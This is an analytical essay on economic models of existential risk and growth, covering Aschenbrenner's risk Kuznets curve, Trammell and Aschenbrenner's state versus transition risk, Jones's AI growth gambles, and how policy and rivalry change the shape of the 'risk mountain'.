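The table applies the four goals to the ten-step mountain and to Gan's full-speed AI scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an M of about 1.4. Gan's scenario includes some transition risk, but the choice between stopping and climbing at a given speed depends only on the total risk. In both cases, δ0 is 0.01% a year and the discount rate is 1% a year. Risk on the far side is at the natural rate, except in the first two rows, which count only human-caused risk and assume that it disappears there.

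| Goal | Stopping is better if | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Ten-step mountain (39%) | Gan's scenario (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive at date T | δ0 × T < X(T) | 1% for a date 100 years away, 10% for 1,000 years | Stop, for dates up to 5,000 years away | Stop, for dates up to about 14,000 years away |
| Lasting without limit | Never, if total risk from growth is finite | Anything short of certainty | Grow | Grow |
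| Longest expected lifespan | M > ln(δ0/δ1) | 99% | Grow | Grow |
| Discounted welfare, life equally good afterwards | M > ln((ρ + δ0)/(ρ + δ1)) | 1% | Stop | Stop |
| Discounted welfare, life twice as good afterwards | M > ln(2(ρ + δ0)/(ρ + δ1)) | 50% | Grow | Stop |

For any date after the climb is over, a tall, narrow peak and a low, broad one with the same area lead to essentially the same choice between stopping and growing. Even the area matters less than one might expect. Gan's scenario has almost three times the cumulative risk of the ten-step mountain, but only one of these choices changes. By contrast, changing the goal can move the acceptable chance of catastrophe from 1% to 99% for the same mountain.

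People may therefore disagree about the risk mountain even when they agree about every hazard rate. A government planning for the next century and a philosopher who wants humanity to last for a million years should reach opposite conclusions from the same curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly observe that, in their later model, the policy that maximises discounted welfare never perfectly matches the one that minimises the chance of catastrophe.

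### Acting as if a long future is possible

The argument so far depends on the world becoming safe after the peak. In a 2020 essay, Aschenbrenner advises people who doubt that it will to act as if it will, because in an extremely fragile world "there is nothing we can do regardless".

The argument works if the goal is to survive indefinitely. If p is the chance that the far side is safe, growth gives a p × e^(−M) chance of surviving indefinitely and stopping gives none, so growth is better however small p is. Aschenbrenner seems to have had this goal in mind, presenting the question of *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as how to "maximize the chances of a flourishing future".

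But even if there is "nothing we can do" to prevent catastrophe, we can still delay it. Suppose the hazard stays at 5% a year forever once the climb begins. The growing society then lasts 20 years on average, while the one that stayed at the foot lasts 10,000. Catastrophe eventually ends both, but anyone who cares about the people living in those 10,000 years has a strong reason to stop.

If the far side is either at the natural rate or as bad as the peak, climbing the ten-step mountain raises expected lifespan as long as p is above about 2%. With a much worse climb, where M is 4, p has to be above 63%. If the goal is instead welfare discounted at 1% a year, and life is twice as good after the ten-step climb in either case, p has to be above 80%. So a society with one of these goals has to estimate how likely the favourable case is rather than assume it.

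Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold, replied to Todd that a world with a very long future ahead of it is "dramatically more valuable" than one certain to end in catastrophe. With this reply, the argument holds if the possible future is long enough. With a billion years at stake instead of 870,000, climbing the ten-step mountain is worth it even if the chance of a safe far side is only 1 in 60,000. The reasoning is then that the doomed worlds count for very little next to an enormous possible gain, rather than that they don't count at all. Anyone who discounts the future, or distrusts bets on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, can reject it.

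In the same reply, Aschenbrenner conceded that the case of a long but finite future needed more thought. If humanity's "growth mode" changed at some stage, he wrote, the probability of reaching that stage might be what mattered, and this "could change the conclusions". Whether stopping would help depends on what caused the change. A stagnant society would never reach a change that required a particular technology, but if the change came at a particular date for some outside reason, the goal would be to survive until then, and stopping would give the best chance of that.

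The forum reply objects that extra safety spending might flatten the curve. Aschenbrenner could answer that a world where this works well enough is, by definition, not extremely fragile. But even spending that only postpones the catastrophe has value for every goal except surviving forever. Halving a permanent hazard of 0.01% a year adds 10,000 years to the expected lifespan of a society that will certainly die out eventually. Todd similarly suggested that extending the life of a doomed civilisation might still be very valuable.

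We also can't easily tell which kind of world we are in. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, fragility depends on two fixed numbers, one for how strongly consumption raises the hazard and one for how strongly safety work lowers it, but the real values may not stay fixed. If safety technology becomes much more effective later, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, a society that measured its fragility today could wrongly conclude that it was doomed. The model also treats all consumption as equally dangerous, so a very fragile society can avoid extinction only by giving up so much that life is no longer worth living. A real society could give up the most dangerous technologies and keep the rest.

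Finally, acting as if a long future is possible favours growth only if that future depends on growth. Another forum user, Alex HT, pointed out in 2020 that safety work might continue after the rest of the economy stopped growing, in which case the hazard could fall to zero even in Aschenbrenner's model. The effect could be large. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety tools improve with time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology stays at its starting level instead of growing as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of lasting forever rises from 14% to 37%.

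## When the danger comes from the act of advancing

The argument for speed assumes that a society accumulates risk by spending time at dangerous levels of technology. Some risk, called transition risk, comes instead from the step to a new level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides give the examples of a frontier virology lab and building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown in advance. If the mountain consists of transition risk, a society that stands still is safe, and hurrying may not help.

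### The urn and the rain

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it.

In the 2019 forum discussion of leopold's draft, riceissa asked how the urn fitted with the claim that growth lowers risk, since faster growth seemed to mean only that people drew the balls faster. If people will draw the same hundred balls either way, drawing them in a decade rather than a century doesn't change their chance of survival. Stopping would improve that chance, because they would never draw the black balls still in the urn.

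riceissa's question about the rain, and why faster growth did not make the hazard curve taller, was the same puzzle in another form. Alex HT explained that the risk in the 2019 model came from producing goods and not from discovering how to make them. Understanding synthetic biology would be harmless, but many laboratories turning out exotic organisms could be dangerous. A given amount of production is then equally dangerous however quickly society reached it, so the curve has no reason to stretch upward.

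Alex HT was less sure that this was right for AI, because once people know how to build a sufficiently powerful system, "the damage might be done", whether they build one or a hundred. Trammell agreed in 2020 that the real hazard at a given time also depends on the "experiments that might go wrong" at that time, and that the model left this out.

### An exponent on speed

The December 2024 draft puts it in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on how fast technology is advancing as well as on its level. Leaving safety policy aside, their hazard rate has the form

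δ = k(A) × Ȧ^ζ

Here k(A) is the hazard at technology level A when society advances by one step a year, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If ζ is zero, speed has no effect on the hazard, and all the risk is state risk. As before, dividing by Ȧ converts risk per year into risk per step:

X = ∫ k(A) × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed halves the width of the hazard curve and multiplies its height by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the area under it by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is exactly 1, the curve gets twice as tall and half as wide, as riceissa expected, and the area stays the same.

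Take the ten-step mountain again, with a hazard rate of 5% a year at a speed of one step a year.

| ζ | M at one step a year | M at two steps a year | Chance of surviving at two steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% |

In this model, the case for acceleration fails if ζ is above 1, whatever the height of the peak. The forum reply had suggested that it fails if the peak is high enough, but a higher peak only makes the effect of acceleration larger, and the direction of that effect depends on ζ. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed adds 0.5 to M on the 5% mountain and 1.0 on a 10% mountain.

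ζ is above 1 if two experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after the other, and below 1 if they are less dangerous. If each carries its own risk regardless of what else is happening, ζ is 1. The first atomic test was close to this case, because if the explosion had been able to ignite the atmosphere in 1945, it would also have done so in 1955. Haste can push ζ above 1, for example if the same few inspectors have to cover twice as many laboratories. ζ could be below 1 if part of the danger comes from keeping a project open, as with a laboratory that stores a live virus until its research is finished.

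Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ, and they call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. They find that safety policy can raise the threshold above 1, so acceleration may lower risk even when simultaneous experiments are somewhat more dangerous. Gan effectively sets ζ at 1 for the transition part of AI risk, which in that model depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Gan's finding that slower development raises total risk when safety research achieves nothing therefore depends on that assumption, and a ζ above 1 could reverse it.

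Slowing down and stopping can have opposite effects on risk. Suppose that ζ is 0.5 and there is no state risk. At one step a year, M is 0.5. At one step a century, M is 5, and the society has less than a 1% chance of surviving all ten steps, because each step is more dangerous when taken slowly. A society that stops completely takes no steps and so runs no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that when all risk is transition risk, complete stagnation is "always the safest path of all", even where faster growth is safer than slower growth.

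This reverses an earlier result. Under state risk, a society that wanted to last forever had to cross the mountain, however high it was, if the far side became safe enough. With only transition risk, a society that stays at the foot is certain to avoid a human-caused catastrophe, while one that crosses the ten-step mountain at the usual pace has a 61% chance of avoiding one. Crossing any mountain, however low, reduces the chance of survival, so the only reason left to cross is that life may be better on the other side.

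### How much risk a better life is worth

In *Life and Growth*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2016, Jones (2010) asks when, if ever, a society should decide that it is rich enough to give up that kind of gamble. Jones calls this a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly every new idea makes people richer, but there is a tiny chance that the next one will kill a great many of them.

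Suppose that each 1% of growth carries a 0.1% chance of extinction. Growing by another 1% then adds 1% of a year's consumption to every future year, at a 0.1% risk of losing all those years of life. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which is Jones's figure for the United States today, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.6% of consumption a year, and growth is worth the risk. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the benefit and the planner stops growth.

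The value of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, because a second car adds less to life than the first, while an extra year of life is worth more if it is comfortable. How quickly this happens depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. Jones finds that people eventually become rich enough to stop growth if γ is 1 or more, but never do if it is below 1. In one of Jones's examples, with γ at 0.5, each generation chooses to become five times as rich as the last and accepts a 33% chance of extinction to do so, and this continues until the society goes extinct.

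Jones's AI model, released in 2023 and published in 2024, has nearly the same structure. Growth of 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction is the same bargain, 0.1% of risk for each 1% of growth. The planner uses AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That is how Jones arrives at 40 years and a 33% total risk for γ at 1, and at four and a half years and 4% for γ at 2. With γ at 3, the planner stops after only 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%. An annual risk of 2% rules out even starting, because each 1% of growth then costs the equivalent of 1.2% of consumption. (Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up".)

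Speed makes no difference to the total risk here. An AI that produced 20% growth at a 2% annual risk would add the same risk for each gain in income as one that produced 10% growth at a 1% annual risk, and the planner would stop at the same income in half the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat both of Jones's models as cases where ζ is 1.

In a second version by Jones, society can keep growing at 2% a year without AI, or it can adopt AI and face an immediate, one-time risk that everyone dies. If people survive, AI brings either 10% annual growth or an instant "singularity" with infinite consumption. It may also halve the death rate from other causes, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

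| γ | 10% growth | Instant singularity | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Halving the death rate changes the last two rows a great deal, but going from 10% growth to infinite consumption barely changes them, because Americans already get nearly all the value that consumption can add to a year of life.

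If the ten-step mountain is treated as a single gamble, its 39% chance of catastrophe is too high for every planner in the table with γ at 2 or 3. A planner with γ close to 1 would refuse the gamble if the only reward were 10% growth, but would accept it for a singularity or a much longer life. Gan's scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which only the planner with γ close to 1 would accept, and only for a singularity.

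Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower these limits. For a singularity that doesn't lengthen life, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because a longer future is at stake. If the singularity also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. Concern for future people is therefore not by itself a reason to reject the risk.

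Jones's stopping rule can fail when risk is shaped like a mountain. In the first version, each 1% of growth is equally dangerous, so if the next step isn't worth taking, neither are the ones after it. On a mountain, the steps beyond the peak are safer. A planner who looks only at the next step might never start a crossing that is worth making as a whole, or might take a few low-risk steps and stop partway up. The planner should weigh the risk of the whole crossing against the value of life beyond it.

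In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, when there is no safety policy, the decision to stop also depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is even slightly above 1, very slow progress carries almost no risk per step, so the planner slows down but never stops. With ζ at 2, a society that crosses the ten-step mountain at one step a century has an M of only 0.005. If ζ is below 1, the planner should make each advance in a sudden leap, because the risk per step falls toward zero as speed rises. In Jones's richer version of the 2010 model, where researchers can also work on life-saving ideas, safety concerns slow growth, perhaps from 4% a year to 1%, without ending it.

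Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. They consider several ways such an AI could cause extinction. Extinction may happen as soon as the AI takes control, which resembles Jones's single gamble. In another scenario, the risk rises with consumption until a random event triggers the catastrophe. This is closer to state risk, except that the risk never falls again, so faster growth only brings the more dangerous levels sooner and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

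Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all. As in Jones's work, that preference depends on a limit to how good life can get. Without that limit, enough abundance can outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

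### The safest speed when both risks are present

In Jones's model, the planner can stop safely because a society that has stopped advancing faces no danger. In reality, nuclear weapons would remain even if research ended tomorrow. Once some state risk like this exists, moving slowly is also dangerous because it prolongs exposure to that risk.

Suppose that technologies already in existence pose a constant background hazard of 0.01% a year until the crossing is over. Advancing adds a transition hazard of 5% a year multiplied by the square of the speed, so ζ is 2. There are ten steps, and the far side is safe. The crossing risk is then

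M = 10 × (0.0001/Ȧ + 0.05 × Ȧ)

The first term is the background risk a society faces during each step, which shrinks as speed rises. The second is the risk of the step itself, which grows with speed.

| Steps a year | Years to cross | Background risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6% |
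| 0.045 | 224 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 63% |

The safest speed is about 0.045 steps a year, or one step every 22 years. At that speed, transition risk and background risk are equal. Going faster raises transition risk and going slower raises background risk, in each case by more than the other risk falls. Taking two steps a year is as dangerous as taking one step every thousand years.

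With ζ at 2, the safest speed is the square root of the ratio of the background hazard to the transition hazard at one step a year. The commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried about a similar case, in which the peak was very high "relative to the dot". Here the peak is 500 times as high as the dot, so the safest speed is about 1/22 of the usual one. In this example, the commenter was right to doubt growth at the usual pace, but the remedy is to slow down rather than stop, because stopping for good would make catastrophe certain, though distant.

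If the background hazard is 1% a year, the safest speed rises to 0.45 steps a year, and the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 36%. If the background hazard is above 5% a year, the safest speed is more than one step a year. Moving faster can therefore reduce the total risk when the present is already dangerous, even if speed adds some danger of its own.

The benefit of slowing down also depends on how far ζ is above 1. With the original background hazard and ζ at 1.5, the lowest chance of catastrophe a society can achieve is 11%. With ζ at 1.1, it is 32%, not much better than the 39% at the usual pace. With ζ at exactly 1, the transition risk is 0.5 at any speed. Going faster then reduces background risk slightly, by at most 0.001 compared with the usual pace, so a society that is going to cross gains almost nothing by hurrying.

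The mix of the two risks would probably change as technology advances. Some technologies may be dangerous to develop but fairly safe to have, and others the reverse. The safest speed would then vary, and society should slow down before a risky step and move on quickly from a level where it is risky to stay. Assuming a single rate of growth throughout is a simplification, and a serious one if the risky steps and the risky levels are far apart.

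### Why any state risk rules out stopping forever

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this result in their December 2025 revision. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1 in the notation above), faster growth raises transition risk, and there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow. In the passage that 2PM quotes, they say that even then, any amount of state risk keeps the safest growth rate above zero.

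In the formula for M, the time needed for each step grows without limit as the speed falls toward zero, and so does the product of that time and any background hazard above zero. This product eventually exceeds the transition risk the society avoids by slowing down, so the safest speed can't be zero. If the background hazard is exactly zero, as in Jones's models, the first term disappears and the argument fails.

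The safest rate of progress can be positive but still very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could easily be high, but that depends on how the background hazard compares with the danger of advancing. In the example, the safest rate is less than a twentieth of the usual one, and every speed between one step a year and one step every 500 years is safer than one step a year. 2PM, however, concludes from the paper that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

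Their point that growth involves no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk likewise applies only below the safest rate, and a society taking one step a year in the example is well above that rate. Moving faster then makes the society rich sooner but increases the risk, which again raises Jones's question of how much risk to accept.

The result also doesn't rule out stopping if the aim is to survive to a particular date. A society that stops at the foot runs a risk of 0.0001 a year. One that crosses at the safest speed runs twice that risk for 224 years and none afterwards. After a century, the first has a 1% chance of having died out and the second 2%. These chances become equal only after about 450 years, and until then no way of crossing is safer than stopping.

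That is still much shorter than the 5,000 years for which stopping was safer when the only alternative was crossing at one step a year. The option of crossing slowly removes most of the case for stopping, at least if ζ is 2. It also makes crossing attractive to anyone who wants civilisation to last as long as possible on average. For them, a 4% chance of catastrophe is worth accepting even if the far side is only about 5% less dangerous than the foot.

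A society that discounts the future will want to cross faster than the safest speed, if it crosses at all. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a better life that begins in 224 years is worth about a tenth of what it would be worth if it began today.

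## Whether growing wealth lowers the peak

In most of the examples so far, each level of technology came with a fixed danger, and society could choose only how fast to advance or whether to advance at all. But if people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, as Aschenbrenner's essay argued, society can partly choose the height of the risk mountain.

Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2019 draft, using a model that divided workers and scientists between consumption and safety. In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler model, in which technology grows by itself and a planner decides how careful to be. In the abstract of their 2025 revision, they still include this as one of two ways growth can lower risk. The other is through technologies that solve the problem directly.

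### What the planner chooses

The technology level A now also measures potential consumption, the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. The planner chooses the share x to keep, so actual consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes to safety. It might pay for pandemic detection, or it might be the income society loses by banning a dangerous production process. The hazard rate is

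δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard if nobody reacts, and halving the consumed share cuts the hazard to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. Suppose technology doubles but consumption stays the same, so that x halves. The hazard is then multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. A society can therefore always become safer by spending all the gains from progress on safety. If β were no greater than α, even this wouldn't lower the hazard, and the only way to avoid catastrophe would be to let consumption fall toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as destroying civilisation by other means.

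The planner maximises discounted welfare and has no special concern for the distant future. As in Jones's models, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

### Why safety comes late

Suppose the planner considers giving up 1% of consumption. The cost in present welfare is 1% of C^(1−γ). The benefit is that the hazard falls by about β%, which is worth β% of δ × v, where v is the discounted value of civilisation's future. The planner therefore takes no precautions as long as

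C^(1−γ) > β × δ × v

If γ is above 1, the left side is large in a poor society because any loss of consumption hurts, and the right side is small because the hazard is low and the future is worth less. Growth shrinks the left side and raises the right. Once the two sides are equal, the planner starts cutting x just fast enough to keep them equal.

The hazard rises at α times the growth rate until that date and falls afterwards. This produces the existential risk Kuznets curve without any change in the planner's values.

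In this version, the hazard rises only while the planner spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "potentially unappealing", since real societies already take some precautions while risk is arguably still growing. In an appendix, they change the formula so that the first precautions are extremely effective for their cost. Safety spending then starts early and grows smoothly while the hazard rises and falls, and the hazard still falls at the same rate in the long run.

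### Why γ has to be above 1

Long-run survival requires a finite area under the hazard curve, and in this model the area is finite only if γ is above 1.

When γ is above 1, how good life can get is limited, however much people consume, so the value of the future, v, has a ceiling. Once v is close to its ceiling, the planner can keep the two sides equal only by making δ fall roughly in proportion to C^(1−γ). Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard falls exponentially and the area under the hazard curve is finite.

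When γ is below 1, life can get better without limit, and the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ). A constant hazard therefore keeps the two sides equal, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is still too slow to prevent catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and cite several macroeconomic studies for a value above 1. Those studies measure how people behave at today's incomes. Long-run survival in the model depends on how people would value consumption at incomes far beyond anyone's experience, and the studies are weaker evidence that γ would still be above 1 at those incomes.

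Growth that never stops can also make catastrophe certain if it is too slow. If technology grows like a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, the hazard falls more slowly. With γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2, k has to be above 5 for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

### The simulated hill

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with those three values, a discount rate of 2% a year and technology growth of 2% a year. They suggest treating the first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is the present. They set the starting level of technology so that a year of life today is worth four times a year's consumption. They scale the hazard to be about 0.1% a year today, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007.

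Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ partly so that the hazard would start falling at about year 100, or 2049, "for clarity in illustration", so the timing of the peak is not a finding. The table gives approximate values calculated from their equations.

| Year | Hazard rate | Share of potential consumption kept | Consumption compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.11% a year | 100% | 1 |
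| 2049 | 0.18% a year | 100% | 1.6 times |
| 2149 | 0.11% a year | 29% | 3.5 times |
| 2349 | 0.04% a year | 2.5% | 17 times |

From 2024 onward, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The ten-year leap forward described earlier raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the same leap from the top of the curve would raise it by about 1.1.

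These numbers are small because of the shape of the curve. The peak is only about 1.6 times as high as today's hazard, whereas the forum commenter who raised the objection imagined a peak far above the present level. The hazard also rises by 2% a year before the peak but eventually falls by only 0.4% a year after it. Only about 8% of the remaining risk comes before the peak. The simulation therefore doesn't test the risk mountain objection.

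Even on this hill, stopping growth isn't obviously worse. A society that stopped growing in 2024 would keep facing today's hazard, and for roughly the next 270 years it would be more likely than the growing society to have survived. After about 400 years, it would have faced as much cumulative risk as the growing society ever will.

The last row of the table also shows how strict policy has to become in the model. By 2349, the planner gives up more than 97% of what people could consume, though they are still much richer than today because potential consumption has grown nearly 700-fold. Ben Snodin's review of the 2019 model, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, considers a similar objection, that almost everyone would eventually work on safety. Snodin didn't find this so implausible, since most people might have to monitor how others used wonderful but dangerous goods.

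### What the planner would do about a high peak

The same equations can model the ten-step mountain. Suppose that, at today's level of wealth, the hazard would be 5% a year for ten years if nobody took precautions, and that the simulation then continues as before. Without precautions, the chance of catastrophe over those ten years is 39%.

The planner would give up about 70% of consumption for those ten years. With β at 2, that keeps the hazard a little under 0.5% a year and lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade to between 4% and 5%. The planner would do this with an ordinary discount rate of 2%, because even the discounted future is too valuable to expose to a 5% annual risk.

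A competent planner therefore removes most of the mountain of risk. A peak as high as the commenter feared could still occur only if safety takes much more spending than the simulation assumes, or if nobody acts as the planner would. The disagreement about the risk mountain is then mostly about policy.

The effect of growing wealth also depends on how safeguards work. In another appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that each unit of consumption could trigger a catastrophe, and that society can add independent safeguards, all of which must fail for the catastrophe to occur. Each added safeguard then multiplies the risk by a fraction, so large reductions are much cheaper. With the simulation's growth rate and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year rather than 0.4%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since one war or one careless government could disable many safeguards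 at once.

### When faster growth shortens civilisation's life

If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, and acceleration can bring it sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge.

With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard rises and then settles at about 0.5% a year, a level at which civilisation can expect to last another 200 years. If society instead stopped at today's technology, with a hazard of about 0.1% a year, it could expect to last more than 900 years. At the technology level of the simulation's first year, it could expect to last more than 4,000. Faster growth only brings society to the higher hazard sooner.

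Life on the plateau keeps getting better without limit, and the planner in this case reasonably thinks the improvement is worth the danger. Someone who cares mainly about how long civilisation lasts would disagree, and for them the objection to growth would be right.

### How policy changes the danger of speed

Policy also changes how high ζ, the exponent on speed, has to be before acceleration raises transition risk. Without policy the threshold is 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner has started taking precautions, it rises to

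1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 at the simulation's values.

Faster progress makes each moment more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. In this model, that sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. If halving the risk of an experiment means halving consumption while it runs, two experiments in sequence require two periods of halved consumption, but two at the same time require only one. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step if the planner doesn't react, but a brief doubling cuts that risk by about a third if the planner is already reacting.

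How realistic this is depends on the kind of safety measure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many laboratories, while each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They warn that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared safety measures.

The higher threshold also applies only once the planner has begun to take precautions, which happens 25 years after the simulated present. Until then the threshold stays at 1, so on this calibration policy gives no extra reason to speed up risky experiments today. A value of ζ close to 5 would also rule out long-run survival in most cases, because survival now requires β to be greater than α + ζ. With β at 2, that would be possible only if later inventions were far less dangerous than earlier ones.

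### Whether restraint can offset dangerous technology

All these results depend on society being able to reduce risk by consuming less. The philosopher David Thorstad doubted this connection in the 2019 model. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considered the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is in a temporary time of perils. But the model tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, more careful consumption may do little to reduce them.

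Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model is "robust to this criticism". They don't explain why in the footnote, but in the newer formula, technology raises the hazard directly. In their transition-risk version, the hazard also depends on the speed of invention. The hazard still rises and then falls in both versions.

This answers part of the criticism, but the assumption that β is greater than α (or α + ζ) remains. It implies that forgoing a technology's benefits can always offset the risk created by its existence. That seems reasonable for a dangerous factory process, which a government can ban. It is less obvious for a pathogen recipe, because banning profitable uses doesn't make anyone forget the recipe. If society can't offset the risk from such knowledge by giving something up, more wealth won't make it safe.

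Snodin mainly objected to the fixed exponents in the 2019 model. The 2024 model has fixed exponents too, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that their results don't depend on them. The hazard can respond differently at different levels of technology, as long as restraint always has at least as strong a proportional effect on it as technology does. Under a few further conditions, growth still eventually leads to safety, and acceleration never lowers the chance of survival.

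But the general result is about the long run. It allows technology to become much more dangerous briefly and safer afterwards, as on a risk mountain, and it sets no limit on how high the peak could be. Snodin therefore seems right to separate the central idea, that richer people would want to spend more on protecting their future, from the detailed curve. Snodin considered the central idea robust, but thought the more specific results, including that faster growth lowers total risk, should change readers' views "a bit, but not much".

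The little evidence on β suggests that safety is much cheaper than in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Spending about 0.06% of the world's consumption would therefore cut the risk by about 5%, which implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation.

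With β at 87 and the simulation's other values, the planner would already be giving up about 3% of consumption, roughly $2.5 trillion a year, to remove about 95% of today's hazard. That figure is unreliable because it extends an estimate for a small amount of spending to an amount more than fifty times as large. But Toby Ord put the money spent specifically on existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts that also have other aims. Even so, the true figure seems unlikely to be close to what the planner would choose, so if safety is really this cheap, the world isn't behaving like the planner.

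### Whether anyone acts like the planner

Shulman made this objection in a comment on Snodin's post. The model treats policy on existential risk as a decision by a single planner for the whole world about how much consumption to trade for safety, and Shulman thought this was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, since nobody planning for all of humanity would spend anything on nuclear war. The planner would also have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak.

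In practice, countries make decisions about safety while fearing their rivals, and each receives only part of the benefit of making the world safer. Their politicians also care more about their term in office than about the long term. Shulman argued that a world that solved these problems could already be both rich and very safe. Until they are solved, wealth isn't the deciding factor, because the fear of being conquered can drive a country to take terrible risks at any level of consumption.

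A reply in the same thread accepted that the world spends too little on safety but thought that neglect of future generations was a bigger reason than neglect of other countries. If the United States valued foreigners as much as its own citizens, its willingness to pay for safety might rise about tenfold. If it stopped discounting the future, its willingness might rise by many orders of magnitude. (A 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury likewise traces underinvestment to both future generations and global public goods.)

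The model gives this reply some support. Late in the simulation, making people 1% richer lowers the hazard by about 0.2%, while lowering the discount rate by 1% of its value lowers the hazard by about 0.8%.

Shulman answered that patience could make conflict worse, because a government that cares about the distant future also cares more about who controls it. During America's nuclear monopoly, for example, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared lasting totalitarianism. Shulman thought people alive today already have enough at stake to pay for plenty of safety, if they could agree on it. The other commenter tentatively considered ordinary carelessness for profit a greater danger than arms races.

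Suppose the planner counts only a tenth of the benefit of safety, as a country might if the rest went to foreigners, and nothing else in the simulation changes. Precautions then start about 80 years later than in the original simulation, and the hazard peaks at nearly 0.9% a year, about eight times today's level. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 falls from 65% to about 11%. A society that stopped growing today would take about 2,100 years, rather than 400, to accumulate as much total risk as the growing society would ever face.

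Underinvestment can turn the low hill into something like the commenter's mountain. Acceleration still isn't harmful, because people still become more careful as they get richer, and with faster growth they spend less time at each dangerous level. But underinvestment makes stopping look much better to anyone concerned with the next several centuries.

Rivalry could have a worse effect. If fear keeps countries from ever taking precautions, x stays at 1 and the hazard keeps rising by 2% a year. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting about 130 years from 2024. Doubling the growth rate cuts that to about 80 years, and stopping growth extends it to about 640. The chance of surviving forever is zero in all three cases.

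*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) presents a more recent model, which suggests that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop once they are rich enough. So the wealth effect can operate even without a single planner. But the competitors often take more risk than a planner would, and the result is better when they trust one another or one of them has a large lead.

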